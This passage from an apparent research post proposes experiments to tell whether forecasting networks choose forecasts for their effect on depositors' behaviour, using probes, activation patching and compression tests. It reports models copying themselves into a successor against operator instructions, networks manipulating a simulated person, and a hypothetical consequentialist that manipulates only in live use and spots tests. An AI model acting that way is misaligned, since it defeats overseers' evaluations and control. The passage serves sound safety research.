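On Maxwell's view, the loss should improve past the threshold while the live forecasts still treat the system like any other machine. On Hubinger's view, networks with detailed self-models should start giving self-consistent forecasts, though his argument allows for some delay. If live forecasts accounted for the network's influence even with no text about the system, that would count against the omission view. Imitators should change only if the new text changes what the imitated person would write.

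Each model also needs a comparison model that reads the same amount of text about a different fictional system. Otherwise, researchers could mistake ordinary knowledge of forecasting systems for a self-model. *Strangers to Themselves* found that asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour about as well as asking it about itself, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.24 respectively.

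Tice and colleagues varied the amount of text about AI, but with too few levels to locate a threshold. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct intervention, fine-tuning models on statements about what they are. This changed the models' choices, although no training example showed the behaviour. The models favoured protecting whatever the statements described them as. Some chose to reproduce themselves in a successor against the operator's instructions, but only when the statements allowed for several instances to exist at once.

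This suggests that a self-description can affect a model's decisions without any reward for using it. But the model was given that description in fine-tuning, so the experiment didn't test the step from "the machine" to "I" that Maxwell and Hubinger disagree about. The experiment also used a single random seed and multiple-choice scenarios, with a language model as the judge.

The simulated text must not describe how the system chooses its forecasts. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* explains how documents saying that a training technique works could make a model behave as if it had worked. Similarly, a document saying that the system calms depositors could teach the network to behave that way. The records should contain forecasts and withdrawals but not motives.

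### Building each procedure and measuring it

Arguments about simplicity would be easier to judge if someone built the rival procedures and measured them. An experimenter could train three separate parts in a shared architecture, then connect them in different ways: a model of banks, a model of depositors' reactions and a search that compares forecasts.

| Procedure | Parts it uses to forecast |
|---|---|
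| Blindness by omission | Model of banks |
| Blindness by cutting | All three, plus a switch that turns off the reactions |
| Honest report | Model of banks; the model of reactions only answers direct questions |
| Full consequentialist | All three |

An imitator would also need a model of the analyst. After joining the parts, the experimenter trains each whole network to give the same answers with as few parameters as possible, so that training can find shortcuts.

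Removing parameters until the live forecasts change estimates circuit size, and rounding the remaining parameters estimates description length. The same networks would also be used to measure sensitivity and the learning coefficient. Damage needs to be measured on live cases because it would almost disappear in an average over mostly historical ones. In the example with slope 0.75, the blind forecaster and the consequentialist differ by 0.2 in expected squared error on live cases, so a broken model of reactions is easy to notice there.

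If a network needs extra machinery to be blind to its own influence, the consequentialist should compress to a smaller size than any blind network that can answer questions about depositors. An honest reporter that compressed further than the consequentialist would be evidence against this. The omission view predicts that the network without a model of reactions is smallest. The imitation view predicts that if the network already has a model of the analyst, calling that model takes less space than a planner with its own goal.

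To test the merging view, an experimenter would compare a network that reuses its forecasting part to predict "the machine" with one that has a separate description of the machine. If the view is right, the network that reuses its forecasting part should be smaller at equal accuracy. If this were true only of transformers that run the same layers twice, Hubinger's argument would apply to fewer systems than he suggested.

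A network's measured size is only an upper limit on the number of parameters its procedure needs, since a better design might use fewer. It also doesn't show which procedure gradient descent tends to produce. To test that, researchers could train each network further on historical cases, with weight decay and many random seeds, and see whether its live behaviour changes. If training favours one procedure, networks that already use it should keep it, and the others should shift towards it.

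Hudson's second experiment is similar. After networks had learned to manipulate the simulated person, Hudson removed the part of the gradient that ran through that person's choice, which made training equivalent to learning from historical data. Manipulation decreased, but it decreased faster and further when the network was trained against a rival prediction of its own, possibly because the person then tried a wider range of actions.

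Hudson's networks had no input that distinguished historical cases from live ones, so their manipulative answers raised the loss and training could correct them. A consequentialist that manipulates only in live cases would make no such errors in training. Weight decay might slowly erode its unused search, or leave it intact if the search shared parameters with something useful. The release experiment could show which happens.

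### Changing what a model represents about its effects

A more direct experiment is to look for a representation of influence inside a trained network. The experimenter gives the network pairs of banks that differ only in how nervous their depositors are, and records its activations just before it makes each forecast. The experimenter then trains a simple classifier to predict the depositors' nervousness from those activations. If the classifier succeeds, that shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, the experimenter copies the relevant activations from the nervous bank's case into the calm bank's and checks whether the forecast changes.

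Suppose the slope is 0.25 for the calm bank and 0.75 for the nervous one. If the copy works, a consequentialist's forecast for the calm bank should rise from 0.15 to 1, a self-consistent forecaster's should rise from 0.27 to 0.8, and a blind forecaster's should stay at 0.2. The experimenter also makes the same change while asking how depositors would react to a particular forecast.

| Does the forecast change? | Does the answer about depositors change? | Likely explanation |
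|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The network uses its influence when forecasting |
| No | Yes | It represents its influence but leaves it out of the forecast |
| No | No | It lacks the representation, or the change missed it |
| Yes | No | The change disturbed something else |

The extra-machinery view predicts the first row for capable networks, and the omission view predicts the third row for networks trained on fixed records without the Gazette's forecasts. If the self-model has merged with the predictor, damaging the part that produces forecasts should also damage the network's predictions about "the machine". If the network is imitating an analyst, changing the simulated analyst's beliefs about depositors should alter the forecast, but changing only the facts should not. The opposite result would be hard to explain under the imitation view.

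Murphy and Megan suggested finding an internal signature of non-myopia in one model and then searching for it in others. Doing this for forecasts would require a model already known to choose forecasts by their effects, and Hudson's networks could serve as a small-scale example. Heidari and colleagues used similar tools in their experiments on evaluation awareness, and changing the activations affected what models wrote. But adding a fixed pattern to activations doesn't always work, as the title of *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* indicates. If an intervention fails to change the forecast, that is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores its own influence, unless the same intervention changes the answer about depositors.

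### Confounds

Blindness by cutting and blindness by omission produce the same forecast of 0.2, so we can't tell them apart from behaviour alone. Asking the model about its influence helps only if it answers honestly. *A case for LLMs as self-predictors* warns that training a model to downplay its identity may teach the model to hide its self-model without erasing it.

Relearning speed is a better clue. The experimenter could fine-tune both networks on a few live cases, rewarding low error after depositors react. The network that cuts its influence should learn quickly because it already has a model of the reactions it needs to exploit, while the other first has to learn how depositors react.

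Another test compares copies of a language model. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), models could send a question to a copy of themselves that had never seen the biasing information. An experimenter could similarly ask two copies for a forecast, without mentioning publication to the first, and telling the second that the forecast will be published but that it should ignore this. Any consistent difference between their answers would show that the second copy did not fully ignore publication.

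A model can also look consequence-blind because it imitates people. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a language model may copy human forecasts from its training data or search results. One example is a question about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on which people had been betting and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. A model that copied them would publish an honest-looking number whatever its own procedure was. If it copied someone who was trying to influence readers, it might look like a consequentialist instead. Using fictional banks reduces the problem, and a commenter on *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs* suggested going further and using an invented language.

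A self-consistent forecast doesn't prove self-awareness either. As *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* points out, a predictor that sees its earlier forecasts can move towards a self-consistent one through repeated use. The experimenter should therefore delete earlier forecasts before each question.

Recognising the test is a more serious problem for language models. A consequentialist that realises the newspaper is fictional expects no depositors to react, so it forecasts 0.2, as it did in training, and the test can't distinguish it from a model that ignores its own influence. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs* adds that Krueger and colleagues' paper is probably in the training data, and suggests testing models before they are capable enough to recognise the test.

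A test with real readers would not need a fictional scenario. It could adapt the experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*. The new version would replace the fixed predictions with a trained model's own, keep the choices harmless, and check whether the model favoured predictions that made people more predictable.

Results from toy networks may also not apply to large models. A network with a million parameters might forecast blindly because it is too small to implement a search, while a larger one trained on the same records might not. Repeating the experiments at several sizes would at least show whether the share of consequentialists changes with size. If it rose from one in 1,000 at a million parameters to one in 100 at ten million, the small networks' blindness would be poor evidence about large ones. If it stayed level, the evidence that large networks forecast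 blindly would be stronger, but only for those trained on similar records.
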